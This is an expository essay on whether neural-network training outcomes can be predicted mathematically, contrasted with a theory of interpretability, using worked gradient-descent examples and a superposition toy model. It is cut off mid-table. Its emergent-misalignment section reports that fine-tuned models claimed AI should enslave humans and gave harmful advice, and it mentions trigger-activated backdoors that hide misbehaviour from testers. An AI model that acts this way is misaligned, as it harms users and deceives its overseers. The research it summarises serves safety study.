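# Whether a comprehensive mathematical theory of neural networks is achievable, and how it differs from a theory of interpretability

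## Neural networks, training and two kinds of theory

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers start with random values and run a procedure, called training, that changes them a little at a time until the function gives good answers on a collection of examples. This process produces the systems that translate documents or hold conversations. The training rule fits on one line, but nobody can work out in advance what a particular run will produce. A comprehensive mathematical theory of neural networks would let a theorist predict what a finished network is like inside and how it behaves from its design, the examples, the measure of success and the training rule. A theory of interpretability has the narrower aim of settling when a description of a finished network's insides is correct. Writers on the subject often treat the two as a single project.

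### What a network computes

A network is usually written f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) is the full list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, a lesson by the math animation producer 3Blue1Brown, uses a network small enough to describe completely, which classifies images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so x consists of 784 brightness values. These feed into a layer of 16 units called neurons, followed by another layer of 16 and then ten output neurons, one for each digit. The output neuron with the highest value gives the answer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

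Every neuron does the same small calculation. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function σ:

a = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A nonlinear function like this is necessary because a stack of purely linear layers amounts to a single linear layer. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, and the arrangement of layers and connections is the architecture. The digit network has 12,960 weights and 42 biases, for a total of 13,002 parameters (people often say "weights" for both). Large language models have billions of parameters and a more elaborate architecture, but the notation f(x; θ) applies to them too.

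### How training changes the numbers

Training needs a single number that measures how wrong the network is. This is the loss, L(θ). For the digit network, 3Blue1Brown takes the difference between each output and the output one would want, squares it, adds up the squares and averages the result over tens of thousands of labelled images. Since the images stay fixed, the loss depends only on θ. Its gradient, ∇L(θ), lists for every parameter how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, again and again:

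θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The number η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

A single neuron without the bend is enough to show a step in numbers. Let f(x; w, b) = wx + b, and let the only training example be the input 2 with the target 3. Start from w = 0.5 and b = 0. The output is 1, the error is 1 − 3 = −2, and the loss is 4. The gradient is 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8 for w and 2 × (−2) = −4 for b. With a learning rate of 0.05, w rises by 0.4 and b by 0.2. The output becomes 2 and the loss falls to 1. Other learning rates lead elsewhere:

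| Learning rate | New w | New b | New output (target 3) | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 6 | 9 |

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 10η, so one can calculate this neuron's entire course of training before it starts. At η = 0.05, the error halves at each step. At η = 0.20, it changes sign at each step without shrinking, and at η = 0.25 it grows without limit. The learning rate, the width and the number of steps are hyperparameters, which are quantities that someone sets before training and that training does not change.

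The starting values, or initialisation, affect which solution gradient descent reaches. Any of the infinitely many pairs with 2w + b = 3 fits the example perfectly. From the start above, gradient descent ends at w = 1.3 and b = 0.4. From w = 0 and b = 0, it ends at w = 1.2 and b = 0.6. For a new input of 4, the first neuron outputs 5.6 and the second 5.4. The training example does not determine which output is right. Gradient descent reaches the solution nearest its starting values. A tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well is called an inductive bias, and every learning system has one.

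Performance on new inputs is usually what matters most. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the standard definitions. The training error of a classifier is the share of its training examples it gets wrong. Its true risk is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same source wrong. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap, and a network generalises well when the gap is small. Nobody can compute the true risk directly, so engineers hold back some labelled examples, the test data, and use the error on those as an estimate.

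For now, good weights for a task like digit classification come from training. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, could write them directly. They asked it for all the weights of a digit classifier in one reply, without tools or access to the images. Over three runs, its networks averaged 49.6% correct. The same architecture reached 96.7% after ordinary training, and simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0%. The exercise lasted three days and included very few runs, and later models may do better.

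### Why nobody can derive the outcome in advance

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a training run by four ingredients: the architecture, the data, the objective (the loss) and the learning rule, in which they include the initialisation and hyperparameters such as the learning rate. An engineer can inspect all four and record every weight, activation and gradient at every step. The governing equations are in the code, whereas researchers who study most other complex systems have to infer them from observation. Simon and colleagues describe the obstacle as "not opacity, but complexity".

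In the one-neuron example, the error shrank by the same factor at every step. Adding a second layer makes training more complex. The gradient for a lower weight then contains the upper weights as factors, so each layer's changes depend on the current state of the other. The ReLU also acts as a switch. If a neuron's total falls below zero for an image, the neuron contributes nothing and its weights get no correction from that image. For the digit network, this means 13,002 coupled equations that all depend on the training images, and no one has a short formula for what makes an image a 3. Simon and colleagues invite the reader to write down a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixel values, and remark that people invented deep learning because this is difficult.

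Running the training procedure shows which weights one network ends up with. With the same starting values and the same order of examples, a computer will reproduce those weights, apart from rounding differences. But each run is an experiment with one outcome, and it doesn't show what would have happened if the network were twice as wide or trained on different images. People want a theory that predicts these results without running the training.

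### Three projects with one object

Sterkenburg and colleagues mention that philosophers distinguish two ways a trained model can be opaque. People may not know what it has learned, or they may not know how it came to learn it. A comprehensive theory concerns how the four ingredients produce a finished network. Mechanistic interpretability is the empirical study of what trained networks have learned, and it looks for the parts and computations behind their behaviour. A theory of interpretability is about the descriptions that interpretability researchers produce and the conditions under which those descriptions are right, so it addresses neither kind of opacity directly.

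We can see the difference by asking whether a small digit classifier contains edge detectors, which are neurons that respond to a short piece of a line in a particular place.

Someone with a comprehensive theory could predict what a network will learn before training it. 3Blue1Brown had motivated the layered design with the hope that the first hidden layer would pick up edges and the next one loops and lines. In the follow-up lesson, 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, the trained network gets about 96% of new images right, but the weights leading into the first hidden layer look almost random, with some loose blobs. Given an image of pure noise, the network confidently outputs a 5. A comprehensive theory would have predicted the blobs, and would also predict which changes to the set-up produce edge detectors. Changing the architecture can do so. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable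 AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers do find edge detectors in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over an image. Changing the loss can also affect what a network learns. An experiment in that paper compared two single-layer digit networks that differed only in their loss. They scored 92.50% and 92.49% on test images, so test accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in their weights. Under the new loss, the weights for each digit resembled a picture of the digit, and most weights for pixels near the border were almost exactly zero. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss, the border weights were not.

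A practitioner of mechanistic interpretability starts from the finished weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. For the digit classifier, one could plot the 784 weights that enter a neuron as an image, guess that the neuron responds to a stroke near the top, and then switch it off to see which digits the network classifies less accurately. In larger networks, single neurons are often poor units of analysis, so researchers look instead for features (properties of the input that the network represents internally, often as directions in its activations) and circuits (sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation). *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes one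 possible reason, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In the digit classifier, looking at the weights is nearly enough to show that there are almost no edge detectors, but it does not explain why.

Suppose a researcher claims to have found an edge detector. A theory of interpretability would specify what makes that claim true and what evidence would establish it. This is a practical problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and extracted its last few layers, which had only three neurons each. They then applied a common test, searching this fragment for circuits that reproduce its answers when run alone, and found 3,209. Many of these may differ by only a connection or two, so the count probably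 overstates how much they disagree. Still, the test cannot identify one circuit as the mechanism, and a researcher who had stopped at the first success would not have known about the others.

A network that somebody designed is easier to interpret than a trained one, because an interpretation can be checked against the designer's plan, and training produces no such plan. Besides the digit classifiers, Goworek and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write a network of 20,486 weights that plays the video game Breakout. Working separately, two language models used the weights and the rules of the game to translate the network into ordinary program code. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both models' interpretations matched the plan that Astra had given.

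Researchers disagree about how far a theory of interpretability can get. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A mathematical philosophy of explanations in mechanistic interpretability*, argue that the fit between an explanation and a model is well defined. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, observe that researchers' attention is moving from what they can see inside a model to how those observations support an explanation. The name is also unsettled. The essay *on developing a mathematical theory of interpretability* begins by calling for a more general mathematical framework for deep learning, which is closer to a comprehensive theory. Its author admits to thinking "clumsily" of the goal as a mathematics of "(the interpretability of) deep learning-based AI", and the brackets leave open which of the two theories is meant.

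### From guarantees to measurement

Theorists studied neural networks long before the networks became useful. In the middle of the twentieth century, when the first mathematical models of neurons appeared, they asked which functions a network can represent, a question known as expressivity. Later they asked when success on a finite sample carries over to new cases, and statistical learning theory provided an answer in the form of worst-case guarantees. Its central notion, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain it, is the capacity of a class of functions, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit any labels. Straight dividing lines have less capacity than quadratic curves, and a network's capacity grows with its number of weights. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class guarantees a small generalisation gap for every possible source of data, given enough examples, if and only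 if its capacity is finite. Smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee, so the practical advice was to keep the class simple, or to give up some fit in exchange for simplicity. Alongside this work, physicists calculated how simple learning models behave on average instead of in the worst case.

Deep networks generalise even though they are more flexible than this advice allows. Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of training images with random ones and trained standard networks without changing any settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. On new images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they were wrong 90% of the time, no better than guessing. Networks of the same kind do well when trained on true labels, so a guarantee that depends only on a network's flexibility cannot explain their success,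 because it must also hold for the networks trained on random labels. With true labels, switching off the usual methods for keeping networks simple made the results only slightly worse. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that none of this refutes the theorems, which concern guarantees that hold for every source of data. A network can do well on photographs without such a guarantee. But researchers who wanted to know why it does well had to study the training process and the data, and they increasingly did so by experiment. Simon and colleagues describe this as a change from a mathematical study of what is possible to a scientific effort to predict what happens, with accurate predictions of typical behaviour valued above rigorous bounds on the worst case. They call the emerging theory learning mechanics.

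## What a comprehensive theory would have to predict

A theory of neural networks is comprehensive if it uses the same principles to predict answers to questions about the course of training, the inside of the finished network and its behaviour, across a wide range of set-ups. It may still leave out most of the detail. A set-up s consists of the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule. Each run also involves random choices r, mainly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. Training turns these into finished parameters, θ = T(s, r), and any question about the finished network, such as its loss on new examples or its output for some input, then has an answer Q(θ). A theory predicts Q if a theorist can use it to work out the answer from s, within a stated margin of error, without carrying out the training.

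Because r is not part of the input, a theorist must also say which networks a prediction is about. A single linear neuron with one training example (input 2, target 3) shows the options. From starting values w₀ and b₀, gradient descent ends at a neuron whose output for the new input 4 is

f(4) = 5.4 + 0.4w₀ − 0.8b₀

If the starting values are zero on average, the output averages 5.4 over many runs. The neuron that started at w₀ = 0.5 and b₀ = 0 outputs 5.6. If both starting values lie between −1 and 1, the output is always between 4.2 and 6.6, which is a worst-case guarantee. One formula gives all three results here, but for large networks, a theorist who can calculate an average over many networks may be able to say very little about any one of them. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use terms from statistical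 physics for this difference, calling an average over many random networks "annealed" and an average over many inputs to one network "quenched".

### Six targets, in rough order of difficulty

| Target | What the theorist may use | A successful prediction | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | The set-up, including network size and amount of data | The loss on new examples | An average over inputs, for a typical network |
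| Good hyperparameters | The set-up with those settings left open, perhaps with small trial runs | Settings about as good as the best ones an expensive search finds | A typical network |
| Order and timing of learning | The set-up and statistics of the data | Which parts of the task the network masters first, and at roughly which step | A typical run |
| Internal representations | The set-up | Features and their geometry, apart from the labelling of neurons | A typical network |
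| Behaviour on inputs unlike the training data | The set-up and a description of the new inputs | The outputs, or how often each kind occurs | A typical network on inputs of the theorist's choice |
| Rare behaviours of one model | The set-up with r, or the finished weights | The probability of the behaviour, however small | One particular network, close to its worst case |

The first thing to predict is the final loss, because it is a single number averaged over many inputs. Engineers already extrapolate it from smaller runs with empirical formulas called scaling laws, and a theory would derive the constants in those formulas instead of fitting them. Predicting performance still would not determine what happens inside the network, as the two digit classifiers in the harmonic loss experiment showed.

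To choose a good learning rate, a theorist only has to know how the possible rates compare. For the single neuron with training input x, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 2η(x² + 1). The best learning rate is therefore 1/(2(x² + 1)), and training diverges above twice that value. With x = 2, these values are 0.1 and 0.2, which can be calculated without a trial run. For large networks, the practical aim is to learn the right settings from small networks. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Jamie Simon compared this to bridge-building. Engineers cannot build the Golden Gate Bridge ten times to find a design that stands up, so they test a small model, and the test is informative only if they know how stresses change with size. A technique called µTransfer does this for the learning rate by specifying how to rescale it as the network gets wider.

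Predicting the order of learning is harder because the theorist has to follow the whole course of training, and two runs can reach the same loss by different routes. The theorist also has to define the parts of the task. This is easy in some simplified networks, where the parts are patterns in the data that can be ranked by strength, but it is much less clear what the parts of "writing English" would be.

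Internal representations raise a similar problem of definition. If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places and keep their connections, the list of weights changes but the function doesn't, so a theory should predict something that survives the swap. Neural collapse, a regularity that Simon and colleagues describe, meets this requirement. Late in the training of a classifier, inputs of the same class produce tightly clustered activations in the last hidden layer, and the centres of the clusters are all the same distance apart. A classifier of the ten digits would have ten clusters, with 45 equal distances between their centres. This is an exact statement about the inside of a network, but it doesn't cover features such as strokes or loops. Predicting those would require a formal definition of a feature, which Simon and colleagues list as an open problem.

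Knowing that a network performs well on ordinary test examples is not enough to predict its output on inputs unlike the training data. To predict that the digit classifier would label pure noise as a 5, a theorist would have to know the inductive bias of its set-up in detail.

Rare behaviours are hard even to measure. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) notes that estimating the frequency of a behaviour that occurs with probability p may take on the order of 1/p samples, or about a billion for a behaviour that appears once in a billion inputs. If the random choices in training decide whether a network has the behaviour at all, the set-up alone can yield only the share of networks that have it. Predicting whether a particular model has it requires r or that model's weights. This target arguably lies outside a comprehensive theory as defined above, but it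 is on the list because anyone who wants to know whether a model is safe to release will ask about that model.

### Why running the network is not a theory

Suppose a laboratory had a computer that could complete any training run in a second. Given the set-up and the random choices, the computer could predict a network's output on any input by training the network and running it. These predictions would never be wrong, but few people would say that the laboratory had a theory of neural networks.

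One reason is that, on a real computer, this kind of prediction takes as long as the event and uses the same electricity. The example obscures this by assuming such a fast computer. A theory should let people find the answer with less computation than simulation requires. Wu and colleagues achieved this in a restricted case, for the average output of a given network over random inputs. Researchers normally estimate this by running many inputs and averaging the results. A single neuron shows why there might be a shortcut. If its total before the ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average activation is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Someone who sampled 10,000 inputs would typically still be off by about 0.006.

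The algorithm of Wu and colleagues extends this calculation to many layers. It summarises the distribution of activations by numbers called cumulants: the means, then the variances and covariances, then higher-order quantities that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. It updates the cumulants exactly at each multiplication by the weights and approximately, using a truncated series, at each nonlinear function. It then reads off the mean at the last layer, without having run any input through the network. For a network of width n and a typical error ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small errors. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm outperformed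 sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. These networks were untrained and had random weights. Trained networks have structure that could make the estimate easier or harder, and the main results do not establish which.

Even if simulation took no compute, the laboratory could try one width after another and still have only a list of results, with no rule for how performance depends on width. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and colleagues work, addresses a related problem in *Competing with sampling*, which is how to state formally what an explanation of a network must make possible. Its first version required an accurate estimate of one average output, but an "explanation" could meet that requirement by simply containing the number. The revised version requires accurate estimates across randomly chosen questions. A theory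 of neural networks should pass the same kind of test across networks.

The laboratory also cannot explain why any of its results came out as they did. According to the Alignment Research Center, sampling shows that a reason exists but not what it is. Knowing the reason can greatly reduce the number of samples needed for a prediction. Consider a detector that goes off when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who only watches the detector would need about 10¹⁸ samples.

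A formula fitted to thousands of past training runs could be quick to compute, accurate and fairly general without giving any reason for what it predicts. Even the explanations that the Alignment Research Center has in mind may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use them to estimate a probability, which would satisfy someone who needs that number but is far from what most scientists mean by understanding.

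### Seven desiderata and a dispute about scope

Simon and colleagues want an understanding that people can share. They propose seven desiderata for learning mechanics, based on what mature branches of physics have achieved:

- *Fundamental*: it starts from a first-principles description of training. Assumptions about the weights may serve as temporary tools, but theorists should eventually derive them.
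- *Mathematical*: it makes unambiguous quantitative statements about important properties of networks.
- *Predictive*: simple, repeatable measurements can confirm or refute its claims.
- *Comprehensive*: it describes the training process, the hidden representations and the final weights in a single picture.
- *Intuitive*: it is simple and illuminating, and favours insight over technical complexity.
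- *Useful*: it reduces the need to tune hyperparameters, helps people design datasets and gives AI safety work a rigorous foundation.
- *Humble*: it comes with a clear account of where it fails. Simon and colleagues expect it to break down for many small or handcrafted networks.

Under the fourth heading, Simon and colleagues add that the theory "will not and should not aim to describe everything". They compare a theory that did so to a map that leaves nothing out, which would have to be as big as the territory and would help nobody. The imaginary laboratory has such a map. Simon and colleagues instead want a theory that gives up detail for insight, mainly by describing coarse statistics such as the loss.

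This choice invites an objection. Critics point out that the paper's title promises a scientific theory of deep learning, while learning mechanics would cover only some aspects of it, albeit important ones. It does not try to work out the algorithm that any particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. In that respect it is less ambitious than even moderate versions of mechanistic interpretability, and if it succeeded completely it would still fall short of the title. (Whether it would be useful within its own scope is a separate dispute.)

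The objection is correct about scope, and Simon and colleagues concede much of it. They divide the study of deep learning into a physics (learning mechanics), a biology (mechanistic interpretability) and a psychology (the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals), and they place learning mechanics farthest from psychology. In the Imbue interview, Simon remarked that it would be very difficult to explain cognition from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics. By this comparison, learning mechanics would support explanations of behaviour but leave much of the explaining to other fields. The paper lists ten open problems that Simon and colleagues expect a theory to solve within a decade. These include the constants in scaling laws, the choice of hyperparameters and the definition of features, but none concerns how often a given model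 will do something rare.

So "comprehensive" in their fourth desideratum is narrower than a definition that includes behaviour on all kinds of input. The difference matters for auditing. Suppose a theory correctly predicted that one in a thousand networks trained in a certain way will give dangerous advice. A company that had trained a network that way would know the odds, but it would still have to examine the network to find out whether it gives such advice. It is therefore fairer to ask only whether a comprehensive theory in the wider sense could have predicted what networks trained that way typically do.

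### Emergent misalignment as a test

In February 2025, researchers released a preprint on an effect they had not expected. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, extends that work and summarises both rounds of experiments. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, meaning they continued its training on a small, specialised collection of examples. The collection had 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code containing a security vulnerability that the answer did not point out.

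As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-out requests. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. They included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and harmful advice. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

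Betley and colleagues' controls narrow down what a theory would have to explain. Fine-tuning on secure code, with an otherwise very similar procedure, did not cause broad misalignment, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. In the most informative control, models learned from the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for use in teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned either, so a theory based only on the code would have made the wrong prediction in one of the two cases. They suggest that the difference lies in the intention that the examples imply.

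Other data sets had the same effect. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences, which often contained numbers like 666. This also caused misalignment, especially when the test questions had a format close to that of the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a similar experiment, in which the numbers came from a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers filtered out numbers with known bad associations, but training on the rest could still cause misalignment. A theorist who considered only what a human reader can see in the data would have had no grounds for predicting this.

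The effect also varies between models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5). But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 models with publicly available weights, mostly among the largest. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate can also shift substantially when researchers re-score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. A theory would therefore have to predict which models show the effect, and researchers would have to agree on what counts as the effect.

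What kind of theory would have predicted it? One that covered only the loss and hyperparameters could have predicted how quickly GPT-4o would learn to write insecure code, and nothing in that prediction would have concerned the question about ruling the world. A theory would need to say how training on one input changes the output for another. For small changes to the parameters, this has a simple form. A training step on an example x′ changes the output for another input x in proportion to

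∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

which measures how far the two outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way. For the single neuron, the gradient at input x is (x, 1). The product for inputs 4 and 2 is 4 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9, while the product of the input 2 with itself is only 5. The first training step at a learning rate of 0.05 accordingly raises the output for the training input from 1 to 2, and the output for the input 4, which the neuron has never seen, from 2 to 3.8.

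A theorist could in principle do the same calculation for a language model, with the insecure code as x′ and the question about ruling the world as x. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models stays close to the conditions in which the approximation holds. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in similar directions for the training prompts and the evaluation prompts, which is compatible with this picture. They could also predict fine-grained alignment scores from the activations that the evaluation prompts produced before the narrow fine-tuning. This prediction relies on a statistical regularity, however, and does not explain why insecure code has the effect and secure code doesn't.

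Both approaches also begin with a finished model. Fine-tuning starts from weights produced by all the earlier training, and whatever connects bad code with bad advice must largely be in those weights already. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a Qwen model that had received no training to be helpful or harmless, so that stage of training cannot be the only source. One hypothesis is that the same internal features contribute to many kinds of harmful output. In support, Betley and colleagues cite Wang and others, who identified a "toxic persona" feature that becomes stronger with training on insecure code and then becomes active on unrelated questions. A theory of representations that could derive such a feature from the original training data would have had a fair chance of predicting emergent misalignment. Nobody can do this yet, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause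 of the broad generalisation as contested. Betley and colleagues call for a science that can predict when and why such changes occur, and note that the effect surprised researchers in the field.

A theory of typical behaviour would still miss a model that gives misaligned answers only when a trigger, such as a specific word, appears in the user's message. Betley and colleagues report that fine-tuning can also produce such a model. On ordinary questions, it may look no different from a harmless one. If the trigger occurs in one message in a million, a tester who doesn't know the word would need about a million messages to see it once.

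## What a theory of interpretability would have to establish

A tester who suspects a hidden trigger in a particular model may have to look inside it, and then needs to know whether the resulting description is correct. In 2023, the essay *on developing a mathematical theory of interpretability* argued that reliable answers would take mathematics that nobody had yet developed. Its author's aim was to keep AI from killing everyone. The case has roughly five premises:

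1. Many people are putting their hopes and resources into low-level interpretability, and its biggest hurdle is to work quickly and reliably on large models.
2. Clearing that hurdle may well require a much more general mathematical theory than exists.
3. Careful mathematics is slow, because people have to find the right statement before they can prove it. Engineering practice changes much faster, and so does the stock of informal observations.
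4. Mathematicians who only react to this stream, by adding rigour afterwards or modelling one observed phenomenon at a time, miss what is best in applied mathematics, where abstractions developed with some freedom later yield predictions.
5. Trained networks are "natural" enough that mathematics can describe at least some of their higher-level aspects.

The essay concludes that experienced researchers should build up the field deliberately and commit to a direction for years. It concedes that this can be worthwhile only if powerful AI is still a long way off.

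The main support for premise 4 is an analogy with algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes. Its rigorous development starts with details, such as the order of a triangle's corners, that seem to have little to do with intuitive questions about holes in a shape. Once the theory is developed, people can apply its methods to spaces that nobody has studied before. The first useful theorems about networks may likewise look irrelevant to safety.

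The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which the author calls only plausible. The essay gives no example of an interpretability result that failed for lack of mathematics, though later work on whether explanations are unique offers some possible examples. Premise 3 describes human mathematicians, so it weakens as AI systems do more of the proving.

Premise 5 worried the author most, and readers disagreed about it in the comments. One replied that networks are as natural as anything else. Another, who had worked in molecular systems biology, thought that some parts of nature are more amenable to mathematics than others. Biologists understand cells far better than they used to, but cannot predict them the way physicists predict the motion of planets. If networks are like cells, he wrote, "we might be in for a hard time". The author guessed that certain aspects of interpretability will be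 more amenable to mathematics than AI systems as a whole.

The former biologist also asked why the project wasn't just a theory of neural networks. The author answered that such a theory would include much that is scientifically interesting but doesn't help people understand and manage AI, then added that the distinction might be smaller than he had thought. Neither of them said what the narrower theory would contain. If it is meant to determine when a description of a network's internals is correct, it needs a definition of a feature and a test of whether an explanation is faithful to the network. It also needs to establish the conditions under which only one explanation passes the test and people can find it.

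### What counts as a feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions of a feature. The first counts any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", even though it looks more like a mixture of two. The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model had discovered and biologists had not. The third counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Elhage and colleagues have the third in mind, but they call it slightly circular and warn against settling on any definition too early. It is also hard to apply, because someone with a small network would have to know what training would produce in a much larger one.

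*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature purely geometrically, as any subspace of the representation space, such as a line or a plane. This definition is exact, but a random direction also satisfies it, so experiments have to test separately whether a feature means anything.

Any definition must also still hold after a change of coordinates, the simplest of which is swapping two neurons. Language models represent each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you applied an invertible linear transformation M to every embedding and its inverse, M⁻¹, to the weights that follow, the model's outputs would be the same, but each number in an embedding would represent something different. So no single number in an embedding has a meaning of its own. Layers with a ReLU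 are different because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neurons special. Features may line up with neurons there, although they often don't.

### Four working assumptions

Most interpretability research proceeds without a settled definition and relies on assumptions about what networks are like inside. Simon and colleagues list four of these assumptions and want learning mechanics to formalise and, where necessary, challenge them.

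Linear representation is the assumption that features correspond to meaningful directions in the space of activations. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". A neuron computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the previous layer stores it as a direction. This makes linear storage convenient, but not necessary. Elhage and colleagues constructed a non-linear representation that several layers can read, and Simon and colleagues cite work by Csordás and others (2024) on recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. A direction that can be used to detect a concept may also be of little use for controlling the model. Joshi and colleagues describe cases in which a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, detects a concept accurately, but pushing the activations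 along the same direction doesn't reliably change what the model does.

Locality means that features and circuits sit in particular parts of the network. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, clearly respond to curves, which is about as local as a feature can be. The evidence for circuits is weaker. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) reports that current search methods often give inconsistent results, and that the circuits they find often fail to reproduce the behaviour or to have the expected effect on it. Joshi and colleagues add that a circuit can look convincing on the test prompts but fail on a different kind of prompt. The mechanisms may still be local, with these failures due to poor search methods.

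The sparsity assumption is that each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs. This is plausible for many features, since most images contain no dog's snout. Researchers rely on the assumption when they use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a long list. People can often name these directions, but this supports the assumption less than it seems to, because the autoencoder is trained to produce sparse combinations whatever the original network is like. Researchers also use language models to describe the directions, then score each description by how well it predicts when its direction is active. Joshi and colleagues cite a finding that these scores can be high even for random structure.

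The fourth assumption is compositionality, that networks build complex computations from simpler, modular ones. The clearest examples are small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition. But 3Blue1Brown's digit classifier did not build loops out of edges, although its design was meant to encourage this. Entangled features also limit what researchers can learn by changing one feature at a time. The former biologist who commented on the 2023 essay listed the composition of mechanisms among the phenomena he most wanted explained.

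All four assumptions are probably true of some parts of some networks. A theory would have to specify which parts and under what conditions, and researchers have started to do this in a small model.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues asked how superposition works, that is, how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Their model receives a list x of feature values, each of which is zero with a fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1. It compresses the list into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to recover it:

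x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The loss is the squared error, with some features weighted as more important than others.

When a model has two dimensions to represent five features, what it learns depends on how sparse the features are. When the features are always present, the model stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

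The cost is interference, which is easy to compute for an exact pentagon with directions of length 1. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. The others are 144° apart and overlap by cos 144° = −0.809. The ReLU removes negative overlaps, and a bias of −0.309 removes the overlap between neighbours. With the features numbered around the pentagon and each active feature at the value 1, the model behaves as follows:

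| Active features | WᵀWx for features 1 to 5 | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

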